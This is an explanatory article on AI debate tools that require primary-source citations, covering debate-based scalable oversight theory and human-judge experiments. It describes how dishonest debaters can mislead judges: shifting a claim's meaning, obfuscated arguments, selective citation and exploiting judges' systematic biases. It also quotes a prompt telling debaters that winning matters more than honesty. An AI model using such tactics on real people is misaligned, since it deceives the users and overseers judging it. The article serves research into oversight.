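# AI debate tools that must cite primary sources, and whether they improve users' reasoning

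## How a two-sided AI debate with required sources works

In an AI debate, two AI models (the debaters) argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge reads the exchange and decides between them. The judge is a paid participant or a third model in experiments, and usually the user in consumer tools. Some of these tools also require the debaters to cite sources for their claims, and the strictest accept only primary sources, meaning the documents that first recorded a finding, figure, decision or statement. A clinical study is a primary source for its own results, a statute for the law it enacts, and a court transcript for what a witness said, but a newspaper report on any of these does not count.

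AI debate began as a 2018 safety proposal by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. They suggested it as a form of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisors cannot fully check themselves. They hoped that a person who could not check an expert's answer unaided could still judge a debate between two experts, each with a motive to expose the other's errors. Debate tools for the public use the same format to help users find a better answer to a question, often one on which they already hold an opinion, rather than to supervise a model.

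### From question to verdict

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) published the prompts and several transcripts of their debates about COVID-19 in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, so their experiment is a convenient example of the procedure.

The first step is to turn an open question ("Are electric cars good or bad for the planet?") into two positions that exclude each other. Some tools have a model do this. In Debate Engine, a web tool whose maker describes it on the page *Truth has two sides*, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, names the two sides and lists four gaps in knowledge to look into before either side has read anything. Rahman and colleagues avoided this step by taking factual claims from a dataset of checked COVID-19 statements, so that one debater argued "true" and the other "false". They screened the claims with GPT-4o and then by hand, keeping 121 whose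 wrong answer sounds plausible, whose style doesn't hint at the right answer, and whose facts a reliable source could confirm.

Next the program assigns each debater a side and gives it sources to cite. For each claim, the researchers ran a Google search, kept the top 15 results and had GPT-4o expand the search snippets into longer passages. They also deliberately added misinformation, often by searching unreliable sites, because the real web contains both accurate and misleading pages.

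In the first round, both debaters write an opening case. Each plans in text that the judge never sees, then writes a length-limited argument that highlights its key evidence and gives the URL of the source page. In the second round, each debater lists the biggest flaws in the other's case and attacks them. In the third, each answers the attacks on its own case. The judge has a turn in every round and can question either side.

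To enforce its sourcing rule, a tool would also have to check the citations before the user sees them by opening each page, looking for the quoted words, and flagging any that are missing. This step can easily become a check of formatting alone. Rahman and colleagues told some of their AI judges to count evidence as verified when a highlighted phrase came with a web address. Their human judges could not check further because they were given the arguments but not the source documents.

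Each human judge recorded an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 before the debate began. After the debate, the judge gave a final verdict by recording both again, with a written reason. A session took about 11 minutes.

### One claim, three rounds

One published transcript concerns the claim that men "often have higher levels of antibodies than women" after exposure to COVID-19. The dataset labels the claim false. The judge, whom the researchers recruited for sceptical views about COVID-19, also thought it false at the start, with a confidence of 53.

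Debater A, arguing "true", cited a study by NHS Blood and Transplant, the British blood service, in which 43% of male donors had plasma rich enough in antibodies for a trial, compared with 29% of female donors. A also cited a Cardiff Metropolitan University finding that men produced three times more antibodies. Debater B, arguing "false", granted that men may produce more at first but said that men's antibodies decline faster, according to work at the Institut Pasteur and Brunel University. The judge asked A whether its studies had measured initial or maintained levels. A replied that they had measured initial levels, and that the claim was about those. B replied that the claim implied lasting levels. The judge then asked B whether its studies had any limitations. B did not answer, and instead argued that "often have higher levels" suggests a persistent condition and that women show stronger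 adaptive immune responses. The judge switched to "true" with a confidence of 78, on the grounds that B had tried to shift the subject and had conceded the point.

By the dataset's label, this debate failed, and it left the judge more confident in the wrong answer than they had been in the right one. The judge's mistake is understandable, though. B had largely conceded A's case, and the remaining dispute was over whether "have higher levels" refers to the first weeks or the months that follow, which the claim doesn't specify. The screening should have removed the claim because it lacks information about time. Neither debater had a reason to tell the judge that the claim might be true on one reading and false on the other, because both were instructed to persuade and reminded that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty".

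The sourcing is no better, since only one of the debaters' five links leads to a journal article. Of the others, one leads to a news site, one to a diagnostics company's site, and two to the press pages of the institutions concerned. Even the journal link doesn't obviously match its sentence, because B credits the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* but the address belongs to BioMed Central, which doesn't publish that journal. Perhaps the linked article discusses a study that appeared in that journal. A reader with access could quickly check this, as well as A's claim that its studies measured initial production. That claim is a little odd for the donor figure, since people give such plasma after they have recovered, but B didn't challenge it.

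### Choices a designer has to make

Rahman and colleagues used GPT-4o on both sides, which keeps the debaters equally capable. According to William Grant, who built a debate tool for an AI alignment course in 2024, debate in theory discourages dishonest arguments only when the debaters are equally capable. If one model is stronger, the judge may reward skill instead of honesty. However, two copies of one model share any errors it learned in training, so they may never dispute those errors. Using different models makes this less likely but makes the match uneven. Bot Bicker, a small web project that shows strong opposing arguments side by side, has used models from three companies (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3). Its maker wants to assign them sides at random and rank them by how often they change readers' minds, assuming that a biased model will do worse when it has to argue against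 its bias.

Assigning sides guarantees opposing arguments, but one model may have to defend an answer it might never have given, and models don't always comply. Grant had planned to run debates about plain facts, but the models of the time refused to argue the incorrect position, so he built a tool for debates on arbitrary topics instead. In the transcripts from the COVID-19 experiment, GPT-4o argues for false claims without protest. If the debaters choose their own sides, each argues for something it rates as likely, and the user can learn something from the choice. But when the evidence is lopsided, both may choose the same side, leaving no debate. Assigning sides on such questions can create false balance, in which two cases look equally well supported although the evidence strongly favours one.

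Debaters can write simultaneously or take turns. If they write simultaneously, neither can tailor its case to the other's or get the last word. If they take turns, each speech can answer the previous one and the exchange is easier to follow, but nobody rebuts the final speaker. Rahman and colleagues combined the two formats. Their opening prompts contain no transcript, so the first speeches are independent of each other. In later rounds, the debaters work from the transcript of earlier rounds. The judge always reads A before B.

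Length limits shape what a debater can do. The rule of thumb in the COVID-19 debates was 100 words of context and 100 of evidence and reasoning per turn, or about 1,200 words for both sides over three rounds. Most people can read that in five or six minutes. A limit also stops a debater from winning by making more assertions than its opponent has room to answer. However, debaters cut qualifications first to fit the limit. In the antibody debate, for example, neither side gave the size of any study.

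Debate tools differ on whether an AI should declare a winner. Debate Engine has GPT-4o deliver a verdict based on a structured summary of what the two sides found, and Grant also uses a third model as judge. Many users want an answer, and without a verdict, weak and strong positions get the same amount of space on the screen. But a user who can scroll to the verdict has little reason to read the debate, and the judging model may make the same mistakes as the debaters. *Designing a Multi-Perspective Search System Using Large Language Models* (Mujumdar, 2024) instead makes neutrality in recommendation one of its design goals. In its prototype, models play stakeholders in an issue and argue with linked evidence.

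### Four strengths of sourcing

"Every claim has a source" can mean at least four things, and they differ a good deal in what they exclude.

The weakest form of citation is a bare link. Requiring one prevents the AI from making a claim without naming a source and, if the software checks that the link works, from citing a page that doesn't exist. But it doesn't ensure that the page contains the claim. All five citations in the antibody debate are bare links.

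When a debater quotes a source, a reader can search the page for the exact words and see within seconds whether they are there. But language models can invent quotations, so an unchecked quotation is no more of a guarantee than a link alone.

A verified quote is one that software has matched word for word against the source. This check catches fabricated and garbled quotations, but it can't tell whether a debater has represented the source fairly. If a study reports that antibody levels were higher in men "among patients admitted to hospital", a debater can quote the sentence without that qualifier, pass the check, and mislead readers. It can also cite a genuine sentence for a conclusion that doesn't follow from it. Matching text therefore can't establish citation support, which is whether a source states or implies the sentence that cites it. The check also depends on the stored text being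 faithful to the original. The source pool in the COVID-19 experiment held snippets that GPT-4o had expanded, so a program that matched quotations against that pool would sometimes have verified GPT-4o's own wording.

A verified quote from a primary source removes the intermediary as well. Debater A would have had to go past the news page to the donor study, where a reader would expect to find when the donors gave their plasma. The source can still be wrong. A study may be small or badly designed, and a debater with a hundred studies to choose from can quote three honestly conducted ones that happen to support its position. A company's annual report is a primary source for what the company told its regulator, but its figures may be wrong.

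A strict primary-source rule would also exclude systematic reviews, the kind of source that is best at exposing a selective choice of studies. A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question, so it is a secondary source for each of them, though a primary source for its own pooled estimate.

### A forerunner, some tools and some near relatives

The best-known forerunner is Project Debater, which IBM began in 2012 and which argued against people. The system, described in *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021), searched an index of about 400 million newspaper articles for single sentences that supported or contested the motion. It added general arguments that people had written or edited beforehand, such as that a ban may create a black market. It also listed claims the opponent might make so that it would have replies ready. The two sides took turns, each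 giving two speeches of up to four minutes and a two-minute closing statement.

At its public debut in February 2019, Project Debater argued for subsidising preschool against Harish Natarajan, a champion debater. The audience voted before and after the debate, and the side that gained more votes won. Slonim and colleagues point out that this was uneven, because 79% of the audience already favoured the subsidy, so the machine could gain at most 21% and Natarajan 87%. The vote also measured persuasion, and preschool subsidies have no known correct answer against which to check the audience's judgement.

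Among recent tools, an equity-research prototype comes closest to strictly requiring primary sources. Given a stock ticker, it fetches the company's latest annual and quarterly reports to the US securities regulator and its most recent earnings call. Two models extract individual claims from this material and link each one to a place in the text or a second in the audio. A "bull" and a "bear" then argue for and against the stock, and the program rejects any citation that is not on the list of extracted claims. Another model ranks the disputed facts by importance, flags assertions without a citation, and identifies what both sides concede. The citation check makes it very hard to cite a document that doesn't exist, but an extraction error would still get through. Because the bull and bear draw on the same list, neither would be likely to catch it.

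ArgsBase, from the University of Groningen, has a looser format. *ARGSBASE* (Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib, 2026) describes a discussion between the user and two models from different developers, in which the user gets at least one of every three turns. A moderator model assigns roles and asks for clarification when someone is vague, and another model keeps a running list of agreements, open questions and arguments. The two debating models are meant to respond to criticism and refine their proposals. They may well disagree, and the discussion doesn't have to converge on one outcome, but no rule makes them hold opposing positions to the end.

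Some larger commercial products sound similar but work differently. Microsoft offers an experimental feature called Model Council in the research agent of its Copilot assistant. It runs one question through GPT and Claude models at the same time, keeps both full reports and adds a summary of where they agree and differ. Perplexity, an AI search company, launched a feature also called Model Council in February 2026. According to Thomson Reuters, it sends a query to three models and has a fourth combine the replies into one answer. CIOL's *Perplexity's Model Council aims to fix the model choice problem* gives Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.0 as examples of the three. Neither Microsoft's instructions nor these accounts of Perplexity's product mention assigning the models opposing sides. The models answer in parallel, so if they all agree, the user doesn't see an opposing argument. Duke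 University's *Using an AI Council to Improve Reasoning, Verification, and Decision Making* (2026) recommends a council whose roles include a skeptic and a citation checker. This is closer to a debate, but the skeptic tests an answer without defending a rival one.

### Better verdicts and better reasoning

Whether a debate helps people depends on what it is compared with. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, which may be wrong. In the COVID-19 experiment, the consultant had an even chance of arguing for the right answer, and both consultants and debaters could cite sources. Debate did better, but because both formats included sources, the comparison tests the effect of opposition and can't show whether the citations helped. Another baseline is the direct answer, which the judge gives without help from any debater. It matters because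 a debate could be better than one misleading adviser and still leave people no better off than they were on their own.

To score the verdicts, researchers need questions with known answers. They count how many verdicts are right, and they look at calibration, which is how well stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Someone who reports 80% confidence on a long run of claims should be right about 80% of the time. (The antibody judge's 78 on one claim says nothing about calibration either way.)

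None of this measures reasoning yet. A user can reach the right verdict because one debater sounded more confident, and the antibody judge reasoned fairly well, noticing an ambiguity and asking about limitations, but reached an answer that the dataset marks wrong. Better reasoning would show in what people do afterward, such as asking the same questions about an ordinary news story that they asked the debaters, or looking for the other side when no program supplies it. This is called transfer, meaning improvement that carries over to questions that nobody debated or to work done without the tool. A debate tool could raise the share of right verdicts while people use it without improving their reasoning, much as a calculator gives correct sums without teaching arithmetic. It could also make people worse at finding objections if they get used to having a machine do it. To test for these effects,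 an experimenter has to have the users return later and judge something new without the tool. Rahman and colleagues instead took both of their measurements on the same claim, a few minutes apart.

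## Theory: when opposing advocates should lead a judge to the truth

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei argued for debate mostly from game theory and computer science, because the language models of the time were too weak to debate. Economists studying human advocates in the 1980s had reached a similar conclusion, that two self-interested parties can, under certain conditions, inform a judge who knows much less than they do. One condition is that neither party can fake its evidence, so the theory is relevant to where evidence comes from as well as to having opposing advocates.

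### The debate game

In the 2018 game, two agents each state an answer and then take turns making short statements. The judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so whatever raises one agent's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount. An agent that notices a flaw in its opponent's case therefore gains by pointing it out, and the two can't both gain by keeping quiet.

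A short debate can stand in for a tree of arguments too large for anyone to read, because each side has reason to use its strongest objection. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no reply that it expects to change the judge's mind. The agents follow a single line of argument, so the judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. But Alice would have used a better objection to Bali if she had one, so when the passport objection fails, the judge has some reason to think her others would fail too. Irving and colleagues compare debate to Go, where a novice who can't recognise a good move can still count the score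 after two strong players have finished.

The theory rests on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The idea is that a liar has to keep a false story consistent with every fact the opponent might raise, while the opponent needs only one fact that doesn't fit. If that is right, honesty is the best strategy, and agents that train by playing against copies of themselves should learn it. Irving and colleagues treat the premise as an unproven empirical claim whose truth could vary by setting, so it might hold for questions about passports but fail for questions about monetary policy.

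Most debate tools depart from this design in two ways. First, they assign the sides, whereas the 2018 game lets both agents give the same answer, so neither has to lie. Second, the hope in 2018 rested on what agents would learn over long training. The theory covers only the best possible play, and simply instructing an existing model to argue for "true" or "false" does nothing to bring either debater near it.

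### How much a weak judge can check

Irving and colleagues supported their proposal with a result from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. A computer can solve problems in the class P quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question (polynomial time). For problems in NP, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Finding the factors of a very large number may take a long time, for instance, but anyone can multiply two proposed factors to check them. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe, though they haven't proved, that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

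If an algorithm that runs in polynomial time replaces the human judge, it can answer only questions in P when working alone. If a single advocate gives it an argument to check, it can answer questions in NP. If two advocates with opposite aims debate for enough rounds and play perfectly, it can answer any question in PSPACE.

Counting prime numbers shows how opposition helps. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below 1,048,576, and the judge can test individual numbers but doesn't have time to test a million. Alice states the total and how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, Bob picks again, and after 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge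 tests to decide the winner. If Alice told the truth throughout, every half Bob could pick was correct, so he loses. The saving grows with the size of the problem. A range of 2 to the power of 100 numbers is far too large to check exhaustively, but takes only 100 rounds of halving.

The judge has very little work to do in this theorem because the debaters do an enormous amount, using unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the comparison with human judges only an analogy. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen and colleagues object that the original framework relies on an honest debater who can simulate an exponential number of steps. They design protocols in which the debater arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even when its computation is limited. These protocols make the mathematics more realistic, but they don't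 show how to split a question like "Are electric cars good for the planet?" in half.

### Pixels that nobody can fake

The 2018 paper also reports one small experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that had learned to recognise digits from a handful of randomly chosen pixels. Only the two debaters saw the whole image. One claimed the true digit, the other claimed a false one, and they took turns revealing one pixel each until the judge had seen four or six. The judge then chose the claimed digit that better fitted those pixels.

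The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels, while the honest debater won 88.9% of the time in six-pixel debates. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The test was fairly hard on the honest debater, because the experimenters tried all nine possible lies for each image and counted a win for the liar if any of them succeeded.

Requiring the liar to name its false digit in advance helped the honest debater considerably. When the liar didn't have to do this and won if the judge settled on any wrong digit, the honest debater's share of wins fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Similarly, a debater in a text debate can change what the disputed claim means halfway through, much as debater B tried to do in the antibody debate.

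The debaters could choose which pixels to show but couldn't alter them, so the experiment models arguing from evidence that can be selected misleadingly but not fabricated. Irving and colleagues regard this restriction as a requirement. They point out that debating whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. The nearest thing to a true pixel in a debate tool is a verified quote, although a quote can lose its context in a way that a pixel can't.

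The judge still made mistakes, most often when the dishonest debater claimed that a digit was an 8 or a 9. It could mistake a 5 for an 8, for example, or a 4 for a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect that this happened because the debaters could reveal only the inked parts of the image. This rule kept an honest debater from refuting a false 8 by showing blank space where an 8 would have a stroke. A debater who wants to show that no good study supports a claim has a similar problem, because there is no document to quote.

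It is hard to say how much of the gain came from opposition. The experimenters compared the debate with random pixels, and someone who can see the picture will often pick more informative pixels than chance does, with or without an opponent. A lone honest helper might have done just as well, though a lone liar would have done much worse. The debaters also had only one simple advantage over the judge, which was that they could see more. Irving later made the general point in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* that debaters have to be better than the judge, but what "better" means depends on the task.

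Irving and colleagues also played an informal game with human debaters and a hidden photograph of a cat or a dog. The debaters could say anything, but each could reveal only one pixel during the game. If Alice says a pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal it and win, so he in effect concedes the claim if he lets it stand. Most claims therefore never need checking. Sourcing in a debate tool could work the same way. If debaters can open each other's sources and win by exposing a misquotation, each has a reason to quote accurately, even if the user never clicks a link.

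### Rivals who can withhold but not lie

The economists' version comes from *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986), in which interested parties give verifiable information to a decision-maker they hope to influence. A party can leave things out, but it can't assert something false.

A sophisticated decision-maker may be able to learn the truth from a single interested party. Suppose a seller can prove a car's mileage but doesn't have to. A shrewd buyer reasons that a seller with low mileage would show it, and takes silence as a sign that the mileage is high. Sellers with middling mileage then have to reveal it to avoid being taken for the worst, until only the worst have reason to stay silent. This works only if the buyer knows what there is to reveal and what the seller wants. A buyer who takes statements at face value and doesn't consider what the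 seller left out will overpay.

Milgrom and Roberts find that competition between informed parties doesn't generally protect a naive buyer. For example, two car makers arguing over whose model is safer both have reason not to mention that the train is safer still. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can lead the buyer to the right conclusion even if he doesn't consider what each party might be hiding. Suppose the full evidence favours side A, but B has revealed three facts that make the reader lean towards B. A now gains by revealing whatever will bring the reader back. B may answer with more facts, and so may A, but once everything has been revealed, the reader reaches the verdict that the full evidence supports, and B has nothing left to change it with. Any wrong verdict therefore leaves one party with both a reason to correct it and the evidence to do so.

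The argument needs more than opposed interests, though:

- Neither side can lie. If misreporting is possible at a tolerable cost, the reader may get two conflicting accounts of the same source and be no wiser.
- The two sides hold all the relevant evidence between them.
- Each side has room to present whatever would correct a wrong verdict.
- The reader weighs the evidence properly once it is in view. Milgrom and Roberts's reader can be naive about the parties' motives, but has to be competent about the facts.

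A two-sided debate tool provides opposing advocates, and verified quotes partly prevent lies. Length limits reduce the room advocates need to argue their case. Users' ability to weigh technical evidence will vary with the user and the topic.

### What a reader can infer from a required citation

Readers may find a claim more credible when a debater cites a source for it. How much more credible they should find it depends on how often debaters cite sources for false claims.

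Suppose a reader thinks a claim 60% likely to be true, which is odds of 3 to 2. By Bayes' rule, the reader's odds after seeing a citation should be

new odds = old odds × (chance of a citation if the claim is true ÷ chance of a citation if the claim is false)

The quantity in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Where citing is voluntary, it can easily be above 1. If writers find a source for 80% of their true claims and 40% of their false ones, the ratio is 2, the odds rise to 3 to 1, and the reader should be 75% confident. But if every claim must carry a citation, and debaters can always comply because some page on the web will support almost anything, the chance of a citation is 100% whether the claim is true or false. The ratio is then 1, the odds stay at 3 to 2, and the mere presence of a citation should not change the reader's confidence. Readers who still find it reassuring are relying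 on a habit from settings where citing was optional.

A stricter rule can restore some of the information by making it harder to cite a source for a false claim. Suppose the tool accepts only verified quotes from primary sources, and debaters find one for 95% of true claims and 60% of false ones. A successful citation now has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 and should raise the reader's confidence in the claim from 60% to about 70%. A failed search is far more informative because it happens for 5% of true claims and 40% of false ones, and it should lower that confidence from 60% to about 16%. A tool with strict sourcing should therefore show when a debater looked for support and found none, instead of dropping the claim.

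The same idea appears in legal theory. Sanchirico, in *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, models a legal process in which a party's fine depends on the evidence it presents, and the cost of producing that evidence depends on how the party behaved. Such evidence can be effective even if it can be faked, provided that faking it is more expensive for those who misbehaved.

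All these ratios are for the presence of a citation, not for what the source contains. A reader who opens the study may find that it followed 40,000 people for ten years, or 12 people for a week, and either finding could have a ratio far from 1. Required citations allow the reader and the opposing debater to make such checks, but the requirement achieves very little if neither does.

### Seventeen studies against three

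Even a reader who checks every citation can be misled, because the debaters choose what to cite. Suppose 20 studies of equal size and quality have tested whether a supplement improves sleep, and 17 found that it does while 3 found that it doesn't. If a debate tool allows each side three citations, both sides can cite real studies and quote them accurately, and the reader will still see three studies on each side.

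From these six studies, the reader can properly infer only that each side has at least three. The debaters didn't choose them at random, and would have shown the same three-three split if the literature were divided 17 to 3, 10 to 10 or 3 to 17, so the likelihood ratio between these possibilities is 1. A reader who took the six for a random sample would naturally conclude that researchers are evenly divided. Six studies drawn at random from the 20 would split three-three only 1.8% of the time under the true 17-to-3 split, but 37% of the time if the 20 were split ten to ten. This reader would therefore treat the six studies as evidence for an even split over the true one, by a factor of about 21.

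If each study independently had a 60% chance of pointing to the right answer, 17 studies against 3 would favour the supplement by about 290 to 1. Real studies share methods and biases, so the true figure would be lower. The reader receives none of this information, even though nobody has said anything false. Psychologists have tested whether readers of balanced cases actually draw the wrong conclusion.

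In Milgrom and Roberts's terms, the supplement's defender has 14 more studies and would reveal them, but the cap of three prevents it. The simplest remedy is to let the defender describe the literature as a whole, by saying that 17 of the 20 studies support the supplement and that the other side has already cited every exception. Irving and colleagues suggest a procedure for statements of this kind, in which one side summarises the evidence and the other may challenge any part of the summary. Here the opponent only has to produce a fourth negative study. If it can't, the reader has good reason to accept the count without reading 20 papers. Irving and colleagues say that the procedure works perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but they aren't sure it works in general. That limitation matters here because studies of different sizes and designs can't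 simply be added up.

A systematic review handles those differences better, because its writers choose studies by a stated rule and can give more weight to large and careful ones. If the tool accepts reviews as sources, a debater can cover all 20 studies with a single citation. The debaters may still choose between rival reviews, and no review can include a study its writers couldn't find.

The tool could also count the studies before it assigns the sides, and print "17 for, 3 against" above the debate. A count ignores quality, so it would mislead where one excellent trial contradicts several poor ones, and its accuracy depends on the quality of the search. But neither debater can influence it, and it would prevent the worst misreading of a debate in which each side cites three studies, which is that the evidence is evenly split.

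### When neither debater can find the flaw

The theory so far depends on the honest debater knowing what is wrong with the other side's case. Barnes and Christiano (2020) found in *Debate update* that this can't be taken for granted. They ran debates with human debaters and judges, many about physics problems, and changed the rules whenever dishonest debaters found a trick. One trick was to make an ambiguous statement and later pick whichever meaning was convenient. They countered it with cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater saved at the moment of the statement. The copy doesn't know which meaning will be useful later.

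They found no fix for what they call obfuscated arguments, in which most steps are correct, at least one is wrong, and neither debater knows which steps are wrong. The honest debater can tell that the conclusion is false, but can only say there must be a mistake somewhere.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits. Mathematicians can prove that it has prime factors but can't say what they are. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, arguing first that it has no prime factor below some number X, and then that it has none above X. One of these claims must be false. But if the honest debater could reliably tell which, they could find the factors by trying one X after another, and nobody knew how to find them. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that the honest debater's proof contains an error somewhere. The judge is left with two long arguments,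 each challenged by an opponent who says it is wrong but can't show where.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because the two arguments look so different. They were more worried by the physics debates, where they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they studied. In their method, the debater starts with the answer to be defended and asserts a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater repeats this step and before long has either arrived at the truth or collected several plausible falsehoods from which almost anything follows.

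They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for the debaters to search for errors, or robust enough to hold up despite a few. In complexity theory terms, this shrinks the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who can also use randomness.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025) offers one reply, which changes what the honest side has to do. One debater, the prover, still divides its argument into steps. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each step is true and doesn't have to name the false one. The prover then has to show that one of these probabilities is wrong. If an argument has 100 steps and a single flaw in an unknown place, the estimator can put 99% on every step. A prover that can't find the flaw either can't improve on those figures, so it gains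 nothing by hiding the flaw.

However, the proof assumes that honest arguments are stable, meaning roughly that tiny changes in the probabilities of their steps don't change their conclusions. It also shows only that a good strategy for the honest side exists, not that training would find it. The research plan in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK AI Security Institute, therefore lists exploration guarantees among the things debate still needs, along with a solution to obfuscated arguments and good human input.

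A hundred-step argument won't fit in a consumer debate with 200-word turns, but a milder form of the problem could still arise when a debater cites a long statistical report containing an error that neither model can find. The opponent may be right to question the report, but the user won't be able to tell whether it is doing so for good reason or because it has no better argument.

### When the judge has a blind spot

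A debater can also win by steering the argument towards a mistake the judge is already inclined to make. The 2018 paper discusses belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. If Alice opens with a falsehood the judge accepts, Bob's refutation may rest on premises that both debaters know to be true but the judge doesn't believe. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) states that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it as a flaw.

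A judge's random mistakes are less of a problem than systematic ones because they favour each side about equally. Irving (2025) notes in *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* that enough repeated questions will average them out. A systematic error stays the same however often one asks, and a capable debater can learn to exploit it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, call this judge hacking, a term they take from a 2026 paper by Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues.

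In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris proposes a jury of several human judges as a partial remedy. It is only partial because adding jurors amplifies whatever tendency they share. If each juror is right 70% of the time and they err independently, a majority of 11 will be right 92% of the time. But if a debater has found a common misconception, and each juror has only a 40% chance of being right on that question, a majority of 11 will be right just 25% of the time, which is worse than a single juror. The jurors therefore need to make different mistakes, and diversity of age or occupation helps only so far as it makes their mistakes differ.

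Carro and colleagues have since tested juries of people and of AI models. AI juries may be hard to diversify, since *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that mixing models from different families didn't make their errors independent.

A tool whose only judge is its user can't use a jury. It could instead ask for the user's opinion at the start and have the opposing debater address the reasons behind it. This might reduce belief bias, but a debater arguing for the wrong answer could use the same information to work out what the user is likely to overlook.

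## Experiments in which debaters quote a text the judge cannot read

Reading comprehension is a convenient way to test debate on people, because the questions have known answers and it is easy to find judges who know less than the debaters. A debater can get to know a short story well in half an hour, and a judge who hasn't read it can't work out what happens from general knowledge. Between 2022 and 2024, four papers reported such experiments with human judges, all using QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, the researchers kept the right answer and a tempting wrong one, and had someone argue for each. Debate made no difference in the two papers from 2022, but it helped in the two that followed.

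### Arguments that added nothing to quotations

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 professional writers to read the stories and argue for an assigned answer in up to 500 characters, with up to three short quotations. Writers earned a bonus of 50 cents for each judge they persuaded to choose a wrong answer and 10 cents for each they persuaded to choose a right one, so they had good reason to make the wrong answers convincing. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to choose and, unlike the judges in the later experiments, could look at the story during that time.

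Workers saw the story alone, the story with both sides' quotations, or the story with both sides' quotations and arguments. Three workers judged each question in each condition, giving about 13,000 judgements on the 1,472 questions in the published dataset. Quotations improved accuracy, but adding arguments did not improve it further. About half the questions had a wrong answer that tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these, workers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations, and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. The order was the same on the other questions.

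A follow-up survey of 91 workers fits this pattern. Those who said they read the quotations were more accurate than those who said they didn't, but there was no such difference for reading the arguments. Nearly a quarter said they distrusted the arguments and had stopped using them. Workers were also about four percentage points more likely to choose an answer for each extra quotation that came with it. A debate tool that lets one side cite more sources may therefore bias the verdict toward that side, whatever the sources contain.

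The writers had worked independently, so none had responded to another's argument. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested whether the lack of rebuttals was the problem by having professional writers add one to each argument. The judges were the 16 best performers from a pilot with 32 freelancers. They had five minutes for each judgement, again with the story in view, and could abstain. They judged once after the opening arguments and again after the rebuttals. In the comparison condition, they saw the quotations without any arguments.

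After the rebuttals, judges were right 72.2% of the time, wrong 20.7% of the time, and otherwise abstained. With quotations alone, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. The researchers then changed the bonuses so that abstaining paid better unless a judge was at least 75% sure. Judges became more cautious, and those who read the arguments were now wrong about as often as those who didn't (13.3% against 13.7%), but still right slightly less often (64.7% against 66.7%). Neither the arguments nor the rebuttals had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

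### How the quote check works

In the later experiments the judge couldn't see the story, so the researchers needed a way to stop debaters from making up quotations. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) highlighted verbatim quotations from the story and listed them in a side panel in the order they appear there. A judge could therefore see that a line one debater presented as the ending came near the beginning.

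Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, automated the check on AI debaters' quotations. The debater puts its quotations between tags, and a program looks for each one in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. Quotations that match exactly appear in green on the human judge's screen, and the rest appear in yellow. A debater can still choose what to quote, but the judge will notice if it invents a line. The check is slightly loose, since a quotation would still match if the debater replaced a question mark with a full stop.

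The word-for-word check also doesn't test what a quotation proves. One question in the two-turn experiment asks about the main concern of an alien ship that is carrying off some humans. The right answer is to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the same line, which would pass the check. In that line, the ship begs a passenger not to hurt himself because its masters would be displeased. The writer defending the right answer took the line at face value, while the other argued that masters who want their captives undamaged are probably bounty hunters, although the story never mentions any.

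### Human debaters and a hidden story

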